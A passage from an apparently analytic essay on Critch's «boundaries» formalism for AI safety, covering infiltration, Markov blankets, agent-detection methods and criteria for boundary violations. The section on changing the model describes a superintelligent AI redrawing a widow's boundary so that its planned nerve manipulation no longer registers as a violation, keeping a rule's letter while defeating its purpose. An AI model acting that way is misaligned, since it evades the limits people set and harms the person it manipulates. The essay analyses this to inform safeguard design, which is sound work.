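This is positive when inside and outside change together in the same step in a way their past doesn't explain. If the same fresh random bit appeared in the widow's brain and in the street at the same moment, Critch's infiltration and exfiltration could both be zero. Rosas and colleagues say such a dependence may be spurious, for example because somebody sampled the system too rarely, or may show that the two halves work as a single whole. In the second case, they doubt it makes sense to describe one half as perceiving and acting on the other.

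### Decision rules

Critch still has to connect the boundary to the widow's ability to run her own life. He does this with a *decision rule*, a function r that takes her present viscera, active boundary and passive boundary, and returns probabilities for her next viscera and active boundary:

r : (V, A, P) → a probability distribution over (V′, A′)

The true transition function T also depends on E, so describing the widow by a decision rule assumes that her environment affects her next thought or movement only through what she already perceives.

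*Description error* measures how badly a rule r describes what happens. Critch leaves the exact measure open and suggests two. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprised you would be, on average, if you used r to predict events that in fact follow T. The other is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It requires a notion of distance between states. Critch requires only that the error be zero exactly when the rule and the truth agree.

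It follows that a perfect rule implies zero infiltration. If r gives the right probabilities in every case without looking at E, then E has nothing to add. With the Kullback–Leibler measure, one can say precisely how the two quantities are related. Let r* be the best possible rule, which gives the actual probabilities of (V′, A′) for someone who knows V, A and P. Then, at each step,

error of r = infiltration + error of r as a description of r*

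Neither term on the right can be negative, so infiltration is the smallest error that any decision rule could achieve. In the implant example with q = ½, the best rule gives a ¾ probability that the widow's brain will match her eye, and its error is 0.31 bits, the same as the infiltration in the table. Critch expects every decision rule for a real system to be somewhat wrong, since no real boundary is perfect.

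The error does not depend on whether the decisions are wise. For example, a rule by which the widow pours a gin at six every evening may describe her very well. Critch allows rules that choose among nearly optimal actions, rules that settle for any action that is good enough, and rules given by a neural network with many adjustable numbers. He writes θ (theta) for the settings that pick out one rule from such a family.

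Critch adds up the description error over a stretch of time and calls the rule a good fit if the total is small. A good fit over a long stretch requires that infiltration stay low throughout and that the system's own decisions don't lead to a state in which the rule stops working. If the widow drinks until she dies of liver failure, a rule that describes her well today won't describe her after her death, and that error adds to the total. The requirement is circular because the rule has to produce decisions under which the same rule continues to hold.

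How much this requirement adds depends on which rules one allows. V, A and P contain every physical detail of her body, so r* is close to the physics of that body, and physics describes a corpse as well as it describes a living woman. With r* as the rule, the definition requires little more than low infiltration. A stone also seems to meet it, since a stone interacts with the world through its surface and follows the rule of staying much as it is. To exclude the stone and distinguish her living body from her corpse, one would have to restrict the family to rules that describe something more like a person, with habits, plans and responses to what she sees. Critch says the particular choice isn't crucial for his purposes, but it would be crucial for anyone who wanted the definition to pick out people.

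### Situation rules and a hospitable environment

The dual of a decision rule is a *situation rule* s, which describes the environment's side:

s : (A, P, E) → a probability distribution over (P′, E′)

A situation rule predicts what will happen around the widow, and what she will perceive, from her actions, her perceptions and the state of her surroundings, but not from her thoughts. It can be exactly right only when exfiltration is zero. A neighbour can use a situation rule to describe the street if he learns how she feels from what she does and says, but not if a scanner is broadcasting her thoughts to the street.

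A situation rule also has to last. Critch calls an environment "sufficiently hospitable" when it doesn't undermine the rule too badly, now or later. He suggests this as a definition of a living system's niche, which he discussed in Part 2 in connection with jobs and work–life balance.

This is an odd meaning for "hospitable" on its own, because a flood that fills the widow's house may satisfy its situation rule perfectly while it drowns her. Critch therefore adds a joint condition for survival, which requires the decision rule and the situation rule each to leave the future validity of both reasonably intact. The flood fails this condition because it ends her decision rule.

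The two halves of the definition are fully symmetric. Swapping V with E and A with P turns infiltration into exfiltration and decision rules into situation rules. Under the definition, the rest of the universe is therefore also a system with a boundary, and the widow is its environment. The mathematics doesn't determine which of the two to protect, so someone has to add that it is the widow.

### Cartesian frames

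Critch describes his formalism as much like a time-extended version of the *Cartesian frame*, a structure Garrabrant introduced in 2020. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it as a set A of acts available to an agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a resulting world to each pair. (A means something wider here than Critch's active boundary.) One of their examples is a driver choosing a road, where the numbers say how much she likes each outcome:

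| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent can choose any row, whatever the column is, so the frame determines what would have happened if the driver had taken the other road. The basic definition doesn't represent time or what she sees, so it doesn't describe how she finds out about the weather.

It also doesn't represent her private thoughts separately. Garrabrant and colleagues generally treat two acts as the same if they lead to the same outcomes in every environment. Suppose the widow can draw her curtains while thinking of her sister or while thinking of nothing. If the listed outcomes don't include her thoughts, the rows for these two acts are identical and merge into one. Critch divides what Garrabrant calls the agent into boundary and viscera, so his definition can represent what happens inside her whether or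 not it affects anything outside.

Unlike Critch's two measures, a frame directly shows what a person can bring about. If the highway closed, the driver would lose a row from her frame, even though only an ordinary road sign had reached her.

### Active inference

The division most similar to Critch's is in Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013), which splits the world into internal, external, sensory and active states. These correspond to Critch's V, E, P and A, and the sensory and active states form a blanket between the other two. His example is a cell, whose surface separates its interior from its surroundings. A candle flame has no such blanket, because gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. He then argues that any system with a blanket will appear to minimise its *free energy*, provided its long-run averages settle down. Free energy here is an upper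 limit on surprise, which is high when the system's sensory states are improbable. A system can keep free energy low by predicting its surroundings well and by acting so that it senses what it usually senses. Friston calls this *active inference*.

Critch found a textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2022) after finishing his second draft, and saw in it a diagram almost identical to his own. The book even describes communities as having boundaries. He took the resemblance as encouraging, but he thinks its assumption that living things minimise free energy is a crucial mistake, for three reasons:

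- Many organisms are better described as *satisficers*, which settle for a good enough result, than as optimisers.
- Organisms can bargain together to save energy and spend it on other goals, however idiosyncratic, and a theory in which they minimise energy overlooks this.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, rather than because they minimise surprise.

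The first objection is stronger than the second. As Critch words it, the second seems to confuse free energy with the energy an organism gets from food. Friston's quantity measures information, so minimising it is not the same as saving calories. The first objection has some force against the book's claim of a single imperative, but less against the weaker claim that things look as if they minimise free energy. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, a more recent statement of the principle, says that any physical thing "looks as if it infers" its environment. A widow who always settles for the nearest shop could look like that too, since surprise is relative to what is usual for her. The weaker claim therefore has a different problem, which is that it excludes very little.

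The third objection matters most for protecting people, because it concerns what a protector should try to preserve. Keeping the widow's surprise low is different from keeping her able to decide, and a mind could keep her surprise low by making her life very monotonous. Critch concludes that active inference isn't quite the right concept for respecting boundaries as a moral precept.

There is another difference, hidden by the similar diagrams, and it favours Critch. Rosas and colleagues write out the condition that work on the free-energy principle usually imposes, in which internal and external states are independent given the sensory and active states *at the same moment*. This treats inside and outside alike, so it can't show which way influence runs. It also implies, in Critch's letters,

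I(V; E) ≤ I(V; A, P)

The widow's viscera can't share more information with the world than they share with her present movements and sensations. Memory breaks this limit. If she remembers her sister's address while sitting in a dark room with her hands in her lap, her brain shares information with the distant house that appears nowhere on her boundary. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that there is rarely reason to expect inside and outside to be independent given only the boundary's present state. Under mild assumptions, they are independent given the whole *history* of sensation and action, which would include the day she learned the address.

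Critch's formulas avoid the problem. Infiltration conditions on V itself, so the observer already knows the memory, and the sister's house adds nothing to a prediction of the widow's next thought. The formulas also don't need long-run averages to converge, which is an advantage when describing creatures that age and die. His phrase "Markov blanket" is a little misleading, though, because it would normally mean that V and E are independent given the present boundary, and zero infiltration and exfiltration don't imply that.

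Philosophers have a broader complaint about this borrowing. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are tools for making inferences within a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to mark the physical edge of an agent. Critch takes his mathematics from Pearl but wants it to identify physical edges. He can reply that W is the world itself, not a model, so a blanket in W is a fact about the world. But nobody will ever have W to work with, so anyone looking for the widow's boundary will have to use a model.

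### Garrabrant's objections

Garrabrant admired Part 3a and said it had shown him that the direction of the arrows, which he had been ignoring, matters. He disagreed with cleanly dividing the boundary into A and P. He suggested defining the active boundary as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive boundary as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Together these cover the whole boundary, but they may overlap.

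Critch answered that he had only said each feature is *primarily* controlled by one side. Given a way of dividing the boundary into many small features, one could measure each side's control with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing credit among contributors. The method adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average amount it contributes when added.

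Suppose a neighbour takes the widow's hand to help her over a step, and the position of the hand is one feature. Suppose also that knowing the state of her viscera removes 0.5 bits of uncertainty about where the hand goes next, knowing the state of the environment removes 0.2 bits, and knowing both removes 0.9 bits. (The numbers are invented, and Critch doesn't specify what to measure.) Her viscera add 0.5 bits if counted first and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if counted second, so their share is the average, 0.6. The environment adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its share is 0.3. The hand belongs to the active boundary because the viscera have the larger share.

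But the diagram has no arrow from the environment to the active boundary, so the neighbour's pull counts as 0.4 bits of infiltration if her present actions and perceptions add nothing to the prediction. If the hand were assigned to the passive boundary, her control of it would count as 0.7 bits of exfiltration. With only two contributors, the Shapley method always picks the assignment with the smaller leak, which is a good reason to use it. It can't remove the leak from a feature that both sides control, so ordinary help of this kind counts as a crossing, though not necessarily as a wrong.

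Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an older draft, but he didn't withdraw the objection. He thought some parts of a boundary will seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither, and he found it too approximate to force them into two exact factors. Rosas and colleagues have a construction close to what he wanted. Starting from any division of the world into an inside and an outside, they take the least information about the inside's past that is needed to predict the outside, and call it the active variable. The sensory variable is the corresponding information about the outside's past. They prove that this pair always exists and is essentially unique. Because the active variable is a feature of the inside and the sensory variable is a feature of the outside, nobody has to assign the hand by majority control. But somebody has to draw the line between inside and outside first,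 and the construction makes what the widow sees part of her environment.

He also objected to the single clock. In his comment on Part 3a, he wrote that time, like boundaries, is mostly a matter of some variables screening off others, so a theory that takes time for granted assumes much of what it should explain. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, he suggests that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary, since that history also helps separate the agent from its environment. He admits that this isn't very practical advice, and says that if simple notions of time let somebody say something interesting about boundaries, that is better than saying nothing.

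The objection is strongest when something in the environment predicts the person. If a superior mind works out on Monday what the widow will decide on Friday, and acts on the answer, its action depends on her decision although no arrow runs backward in time. Critch's diagram can trace the connection to facts about her that had already reached the environment, but it can't treat the mind's calculation and her decision as the same decision in two places.

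Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent regards everything that runs its function as itself. Critch replies that one still has to decide which algorithms are the same and where their inputs and outputs lie, so the theory only moves the question of where to draw the boundary from physical space to the space of possible algorithms.

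## Locating a person's boundary in a model of the world

Given a division of the world into viscera, boundary and environment, Critch's formulas score it in bits, but someone has to propose the division first. A superior mind told to respect the widow's boundary would have to find her in its own model of the world. The most detailed version of that model might list only the contents of small regions of space, with nothing labelled "widow". Ideally, her boundary would still show up as a place where little information gets through. If it shows up only after someone has marked where she is, the definition presupposes the person it is supposed to find.

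### The grasshopper and the empty air

The AI safety researcher Sam Eisenstat came up with a short argument that the definition presupposes the person, and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, published it in 2023. The argument applies to Markov blankets in general, in a causal diagram where each variable is the content of one small region at one moment. If a thing stays put, or moves in a fixed direction at a fixed speed, you can draw a blanket around its path. Drawing one is a problem when the path depends on what the thing senses, as it does for nearly everything we would call an agent.

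Demski's example was a grasshopper that might hop either way. Suppose it sits on the middle of three patches of ground, a shadow falls from the left or the right with equal probability, and it hops away from the shadow. The inside of the blanket has to be a fixed list of patches and moments. These are the options for the moment after the hop:

| Patches on the list | If it hops left | If it hops right |
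| --- | --- | --- |
| Left only | Grasshopper inside | Only air inside |
| Right only | Only air inside | Grasshopper inside |
| Left and right | Grasshopper and an empty patch | Grasshopper and an empty patch |
| Neither | Grasshopper outside | Grasshopper outside |

No list contains the grasshopper and nothing else in both cases. The problem gets worse with time. If the grasshopper moves one patch left or right at every hop, then after ten hops it could be on any of eleven patches, so a list certain to include it must also include ten empty ones. If the widow walks for an hour at three miles an hour, she could end up anywhere in an area of about 28 square miles, so a blanket certain to contain her would also contain her neighbours.

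Demski called it a mathematical error to locate a person's Markov blanket by observing which way she went, because a blanket is a property of the model's probabilities before the outcome is known. Once everything is known, any set of variables qualifies as a blanket. The only solution he saw was to give the model a variable for each moment of the person's life, wherever she happens to be. But then the model contains the person from the start, and you don't need a blanket to find her.

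Lakin wrote up the grasshopper case as a fictional conversation, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. In it, Demski says that no existing framework he knows of does better, including Cartesian frames and active inference, though he sees no reason why one couldn't exist. Lakin noted that three other alignment researchers had told him they didn't understand the criticism and strongly disagreed with it.

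### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth answered that Demski was using too narrow a notion of a blanket. Demski's blankets were "structural", or sets of points that cut the diagram in two. In the wider sense, a blanket is any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent once you know its value, and a random variable can be a complicated function of the whole state of the world. "The temperature of the grasshopper's shell" is one such function. Its value comes from whichever patch the grasshopper hops to, left or right. Critch's definition already allows this, since his four parts needn't be regions of space.

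Another commenter made a similar point from physics. A scientist who models a grasshopper treats its hunger, temperature and distance from nearby smells as properties of the grasshopper, and a hop changes those properties without changing the boundary. Someone in the thread then asked how an AI system would locate these properties.

Wentworth raised the objection he had expected from Demski. Anyone who knows which function is the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is, so the simple version of the idea doesn't explain where the agent is. Demski, who by then had more or less changed sides, replied that you can know that skin temperature, the light falling on the skin and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

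Demski is right about location, but "the temperature of the widow's skin, wherever it is" still requires a way of recognising her skin, which is much of what the blanket was supposed to provide. Without a way to recognise it, the search is hopeless. Ten patches that are each empty or full have 1,024 possible states, and those states have 2 to the power of 1,024 different yes-or-no features, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these features correspond to nothing a person would recognise, and many trivial divisions would pass the test. For example, an "inside" that never changes is independent of everything.

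Demski marked his post as no longer endorsed because it had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal diagram. The retraction was partial, since he also pointed out that the wider notion may lose the direction of influence. When you build a blanket from the variables of a causal diagram, the arrows show that direction, but an arbitrary function of the state has no arrows. Critch needs them to tell inputs from outputs, such as the widow's eye from her hand, and infiltration from exfiltration. Demski reported that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions.

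A commenter suggested recovering the arrows through *causal abstraction*. You draw a coarse causal diagram, with variables such as "lamp", "eye" and "brain", on top of the detailed one, and specify which detailed states correspond to which coarse ones. The coarse diagram is acceptable only if intervening on a coarse variable has the same effect as intervening on the details beneath it. "The widow's skin is at 38 degrees" would probably fail this test, because a hot bath and a fever both produce that temperature but affect her very differently. "Light reaches her eye" does better, because it hardly matters which lamp the light came from. This requirement would rule out most of the absurd features, but nobody in the thread showed that it would leave only one boundary.

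### Finding a boundary by experiment

Even with the right variables, infiltration depends on which histories of the world the distribution φ includes. Dalcy, the LessWrong writer who raised this problem about Lenia, proposed that the histories in φ should be ones that stable mechanisms in the world would produce. A gun that fires in random directions is such a mechanism, so histories containing its bullets belong in φ. A history in which everything decays into noise because somebody set the starting conditions with extreme precision should get little weight.

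Anyone who knows the mechanisms can also change one thing, hold the rest fixed and see what responds. Dalcy therefore concluded that boundaries should be based on interventions, in the sense of Pearl's theory of causation. Interventions would reveal the implant that Critch's measure misses when the widow watches the transmitter's warning light. If an experimenter covered the light and switched the transmitter according to coin tosses, the response in the widow's brain would match the coin, giving one full bit of information per toss.

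This is hard to apply to people because many of the informative experiments would themselves cross the boundary. For example, an informative test of whether anything can get past the widow's senses is to try to get something past them. A superior mind could experiment on a simulation instead, but somebody would have to know that the simulation put her boundary in the right place. The mind is also one of the mechanisms. If it has never drugged anybody's water, a φ based on its past conduct will leave out drugged water. The relevant histories include everything the mind *could* do, and the mind itself probably knows best what that is.

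Dalcy's example of an interventional method came from DeepMind, in *Discovering Agents* by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30 per cent. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and lets the mouse learn this, the percentages swap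 and the mouse starts choosing left.

The diagram has ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a *mechanism variable* that controls how it behaves, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's decision rule. The algorithm changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond, then cuts some of the links and repeats the test. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Its response to the cheese doesn't disappear in the same way. The algorithm therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal of that decision.

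Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because humans can be told that their actions have new consequences and will usually adapt. This is a reasonable argument rather than an experimental result. If the corner shop stopped selling gin, the widow would presumably go elsewhere. But they also say that humans can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and as manipulable as tools in others. A woman who kept walking to the same shop out of habit would fail the test for that decision, and she might need protection even more.

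The method identifies decisions and their purposes, rather than a boundary, among variables that somebody has already chosen. It has no category for viscera, so private thoughts that never affect a decision wouldn't appear in its results. DeepMind (2022) describes the process as a way to help assess whether a system contains an agent, which is a more modest aim than finding the agent's boundary.

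Its guarantee of a correct result requires the strong assumptions that every agent responds optimally in every situation and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. The basic search is also slow, because it tests every ordered pair of variables under every setting of the others. With 20 two-valued variables, that could mean 20 × 19 × 2¹⁸, or about 100 million tests. In a comment, Kenton suggested merging variables. He had no results on this, but expected that merging would preserve the presence of agency. It might not preserve the exact number of agents, which matters a great deal for protecting people.

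A LessWrong writer admired the paper but thought its variables were very convenient. In a block world like Minecraft, modelled as a grid of locations, no single location is an agent, because agents move. The writer guessed that the algorithm would label everything an agent. Eisenstat's problem with the grasshopper therefore also arises with experiments.

### More boundaries than one

Even if these difficulties go away and a superior mind finds a boundary that passes every test, it may find others that pass too. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and his co-authors, presses this point and accuses Friston's followers of confusing the map with the territory. Writers on the free-energy principle have used Markov blankets to determine where minds and organisms end, and some have applied the principle to the Earth's climate. The paper argues that these writers must either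 keep to the modest statistical idea, which establishes nothing about the world, or add further premises, in which case their conclusions depend mostly on those premises.

Critch's definition has such premises too. Someone has to choose the variables, the length of a time step, the histories and the family of decision rules. Not all of these choices are arbitrary, but different ones could give the widow a different boundary.

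One of the 35 commentaries published with the paper argued that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is not arbitrary and doesn't imply that boundaries are only modelling tools. This seems right for biology, where one researcher can study a liver cell, another the liver and a third the patient, each with a real boundary. It helps a protector less, because these boundaries can conflict. A surgeon who removes a diseased kidney destroys the kidney's boundary to keep the patient's intact, and information flow alone doesn't determine which matters more.

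*What's special about space?* (2022), another commentary, argues that blankets can have different interpretations in different systems, but that this depends on the model that determines the blanket rather than on the type of blanket. It also considers when a model's blanket can be read as a physical boundary in space. This is a good defence of blankets as a tool, but it is also a warning for anyone who wants to limit a superior mind, because the boundary is under the control of whoever controls the model.

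Some defenders of the free-energy principle say much the same. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, observe that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, and that a blanket shows only one possible way of dividing a system. To select the blankets that correspond to things, they add a preference for the simplest description of the whole system. They do not claim that the labels this produces have any metaphysical significance. In their view, good labels are useful for prediction and data compression.

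Philosophers disagree about what Markov blankets imply for the view that minds extend into the body and the surrounding world. Jakob Hohwy held that an agent's having a Markov blanket counts against this view. Clark draws the opposite conclusion in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. He argues that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or stationary boundary in biological agents, and that this supports the extended-mind view. Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein side with Clark in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*.

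If they are right, the widow's reading glasses could be part of her passive boundary while she wears them and ordinary objects when she puts them down. That seems harmless. But now suppose that her memory is failing and she relies on an assistant, run by the superior mind, to remind her whom she has quarrelled with and why. The assistant does for her what a diary might, with a better claim to being part of her mind, since she consults it all day. On the extended view, the superior mind now runs part of her viscera, and when it edits a memory, no information crosses from outside to inside. A protector could refuse to count any tool that the mind controls as part of the person. That would be sensible, but the reason for it is a worry about power and owes nothing to the mathematics of blankets. (Extending the boundary to property and loved ones raises separate problems.)

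### A fetus, a dying woman and a pair of solar panels

A fetus can have a boundary in Critch's sense if one counts the placenta and the umbilical cord as part of it. The blood that arrives is then mainly passive boundary, while the fetus's movements and the substances it sends back are mainly active. This boundary lies entirely within the mother's viscera. A drug she swallows passes through her gut and then the placenta, so it need not bypass either boundary. A commenter on one of Lakin's posts recalled a discussion in which the biologist Michael Levin seemed to define an organism's boundary by a shared electromagnetic field and Bernardo Kastrup by a shared metabolism. The metabolic criterion would probably put mother and fetus inside one boundary until birth.

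The formulas can give a good score to the mother alone, to the fetus alone and to the two together. They also don't identify a moment when a new person begins, because the relevant quantities change gradually. In these terms, birth is a change in channels, with air, milk and sound replacing the cord. A protector would therefore have to decide on other grounds which of these systems counts as a person and whose boundary prevails when they conflict.

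The end of life causes a different problem, because a decision rule stops fitting a person when she dies. If the mind checks the fit over the next ten years, the widow scores well at sixty, in decent health, but badly when she has a month to live, although her skin and senses separate her from the world as well as ever. A mind that protected people in proportion to this score would protect the dying less. Shortening the period to a day would fix that, but it would also admit things that hold together for only a day. A patient under anaesthetic can't learn that her actions have new consequences, so the test in *Discovering Agents* has to cover the time after she wakes.

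The clearest example for groups comes from a simulation in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025). Gunnar Zarncke found that his algorithm classified several separate solar panels as a single agent if they responded to the sun in the same way. This surprised him at first, but he came to think it made sense. Suppose that two panels each register whether the sun is out, and that it is out half the time. Their states share one bit of information, the most they could, so a method that groups variables by shared information will put them together. Yet Critch's infiltration is zero for each panel separately, because its own sensor already explains what it does next. It is also zero for the pair, so infiltration gives no reason to prefer one boundary around both panels or a boundary around each.

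Zarncke's algorithm also quickly merged agents that shared resources or interacted, and family members do both. If a superior mind protected the family as one system, it would detect no boundary crossing when a father controlled every hour of his daughter's day, because it would all happen inside the family's boundary. Critch wants boundaries at several levels, for persons and for groups, which avoids this outcome. But the mind would still need to know that the daughter has her own boundary to protect, and low leakage across the family's boundary doesn't establish that.

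### Tests of the detection methods

Beck and Ramstead come closest to solving Eisenstat's problem. At every moment, their algorithm labels each small element of a system as object, boundary or environment, and the labels can change as the object moves. It also infers a few hidden variables that summarise each group, and allows no direct influence between the object's variables and the environment's. An element must be part of the boundary before it can switch from object to environment. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the run that scored best on a measure combining fit to the data with simplicity.

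One of their systems was a simulated fuse. The flame consists of different matter at each moment, but the label "object" moved with it along the fuse, and when one flame went out, its label disappeared. So the algorithm can, in principle, track a boundary that moves and ends. It sometimes labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but these less sensible answers scored worse.

The algorithm gave more than one answer for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of five hanging balls. Most often, it labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly at each collision. Its second most common answer labelled the stationary balls as the boundary, with a moving ball on one side as the object and one on the other side as the environment. Beck and Ramstead count this as a success because people also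 see the toy in both ways. I agree if the aim is to imitate human perception, but the result is less reassuring as a guide to what should be protected, because even this simple toy has two plausible boundaries.

In their simulated cell, the algorithm could use up to eleven objects and found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Several of these are the same thing at different stages. An algorithm that relabels a membrane when it grows more complex might also relabel a person after puberty or a stroke, and someone would still have to specify that both labels belong to the same person.

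| Work | What the authors applied it to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kenton and colleagues | Small causal models, such as the mouse | Labels for decisions and goals |
| Rosas and colleagues | No data; the work is theoretical | Sensory and active variables for any division the user supplies |
| Beck and Ramstead | Simulated cradle, fuse, cell and a chaotic system called the Lorenz attractor | Moving boundaries, sometimes with rivals |
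| Zarncke | Simulated simple controllers | Separate agents, unless they interact or act alike |

None of these tests involved a human being. Rosas and colleagues can compare divisions by measuring the dependence that their construction can't explain, which is greater when a division fits worse, but they haven't used this to locate a person. Zarncke writes that his method can't yet discover agents in real-world data, and that it fails if one can't observe enough of an agent's internals, which rules out humans. It also tends to misclassify variables that rarely change. The widow's refusal to speak to her sister hasn't changed in ten years, so the method could easily misclassify it from a year of recordings. Related work has continued with *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference* (Muppidi, 2025), which addresses discovery from raw perceptual data, and *Artificial Empathy* (2026),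 which combines detecting agents with reconstructing their policies.

Zarncke is encouraged that humans identify agents in complex data fairly well, which proves that it can be done. A superhuman AI trained on human records would hardly need a Markov blanket to find a person, since it could recognise her face. The formulas may be more useful for finding leaks in a boundary that people have already drawn roughly. That would probably be enough for Dalrymple's purposes, but not for Critch's.

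### Changing the model and keeping the rule

People might mark a person's boundary in an AI's model of the world today, but a superintelligent AI will keep improving its model. Suppose it must keep infiltration into every person below 0.01 bits per step, and it sincerely wants a widow to stop drinking. It plans to act on the nerve between her ear and brain so that at six every evening she hears something that puts her off gin.

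In a simplified version, the ear's signal and the mind's transmitter are independent fair bits. At each step, the nerve copies the transmitter half the time and the ear otherwise, and one step later the brain copies the nerve. In the mind's present model, the ear is the passive boundary, and the nerve and brain are viscera. Infiltration is 0.31 bits, the same as for the implant that took control half the time. This is 31 times the limit, so the plan is forbidden.

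Now the mind adopts a new model of the human body in which the nerve is part of the organ of hearing. This isn't absurd, since a nerve carries signals inward as an ear does. The nerve therefore moves from the viscera to the passive boundary, on which the environment may act freely. Only the brain is left inside, and its next state depends on the nerve, whose state the observer now already knows, so infiltration is zero. The mind still follows the rule exactly as written, but the widow hears exactly what she would have heard before.

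A limit on exfiltration would help somewhat. Real brains send signals back towards the ear, and in the new model these would run from the viscera to the passive boundary, where there should be no arrow. The further inward the mind moved the line, the more of these signals would usually cross it. But if the mind assigned the whole brain to the passive boundary and left the viscera empty, both measures could be zero again. Ruling this out requires the further assumption that the widow's thoughts belong inside, which can't be established by counting bits.

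The mind could do any of this without being dishonest. Possati's *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) extends Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to the design of products such as cups. The original algorithm looks for the boundary that the data best support. Possati's version also penalizes a boundary for each requirement it fails to meet, such as a target for how it should behave. When the data are weak, the requirements mostly determine which boundary is chosen, and when the data are uninformative, the requirements alone determine it. A gradual change in the requirements can also make the chosen boundary jump from one type to another.

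This is the purpose of the method for a designer, because a cup should have whatever surface makes it work as a cup. But if a mind included "help people drink less" among its requirements and then looked honestly for the best model, it would tend to favour boundaries that permit its plans wherever the evidence left a choice, as the cradle example suggests it sometimes will.

One safeguard would be to make the mind respect every boundary that fits the evidence about equally well. This would protect the nerve, which is inside the boundary in at least one good model. It could also forbid ordinary conversation if another good model had the eardrum inside, because every spoken word would then reach the viscera directly. A simpler safeguard is to freeze the model that people have approved. That would work until the widow went deaf and chose to have a cochlear implant, which sends sound signals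 straight to the nerve. The frozen model would then count each word she heard through it as infiltration. Someone would have to be able to move the boundary for her, and that should not be the mind it restrains.

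## What counts as a crossing, and which crossings are wrongs

A surgeon who fits the widow with a cochlear implant at her request does her no wrong, although the device sends signals straight to a nerve, but fitting it while she slept would wrong her badly. So even if everyone agreed on where her boundary lies, a superior mind would still have to know which events cross it and which of those crossings wrong her. Lakin, Critch and Dalrymple each have an answer, and they disagree about some ordinary events.

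### Three criteria

Lakin's criterion is the simplest. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (Lakin, 2024) measures the "piercing" of a person's membrane by infiltration across her Markov blanket, and takes low infiltration as a sign that the membrane is intact. Lakin had earlier defined a boundary violation as infiltration, which leaves no room for a harmless crossing. He offers the criterion as a bare minimum. Someone whose membrane stays intact is safe and controls what is inside it, but the criterion doesn't require anything good to happen to her in the outside world.

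Critch allows for harmless crossings. His example in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* is a pair of paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up and exchange DNA with Bailey. This crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it as long as Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and decides that Bailey will open up too. If Alex instead released a chemical that dissolved Bailey's membrane, the DNA might end up in the same place, but Bailey would not have decided to open up.

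Dalrymple gave his criterion in a reply to a commenter who had asked Lakin what "piercing" means. (Lakin credits him with it twice. Lakin's post refers readers to "davidad's comment", and a note of January 2024 in Lakin's compilation points to davidad's reply about specific examples of violations.) His definition is dense, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Take a detailed model of the physical world, which can predict what happens with a given action and without it.
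2. On top of it, build a simpler model with variables for the person's inside, her boundary and her surroundings, and with no arrows that bypass the boundary.
3. Build the best rival model that uses the same variables but may contain any arrows, including ones that bypass the boundary.
4. Compare the two models' prediction errors. The action pierces the boundary if it makes the simpler model do worse relative to its rival than it would have done without the action.

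Comparison with the rival model controls for ordinary unpredictability. If the widow sneezes for no apparent reason, neither model predicts it, so the gap between them stays the same.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The simpler model gives the widow a 1 in 1,000 chance of fainting when she hears a loud noise. A superior mind sounds a siren so powerful that she faints half the time. The rival model can take the siren's real power into account, so it correctly predicts 50 per cent. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gap between the models is:

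0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 4 bits

If the siren stays silent and the simpler model is otherwise accurate, the gap is zero, so sounding the siren pierces her boundary. But Critch's measure of infiltration could still be zero, because the noise reaches her only through her ears. The two criteria differ because Dalrymple's simpler model describes a person living under ordinary conditions. The model can fail because an influence bypassed her senses, or because something came through them that no ordinary life contains. Lakin counts only the first kind of failure. Dalrymple says that ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, but a sound does if it causes damage or exceeds the boundary's "operating conditions".

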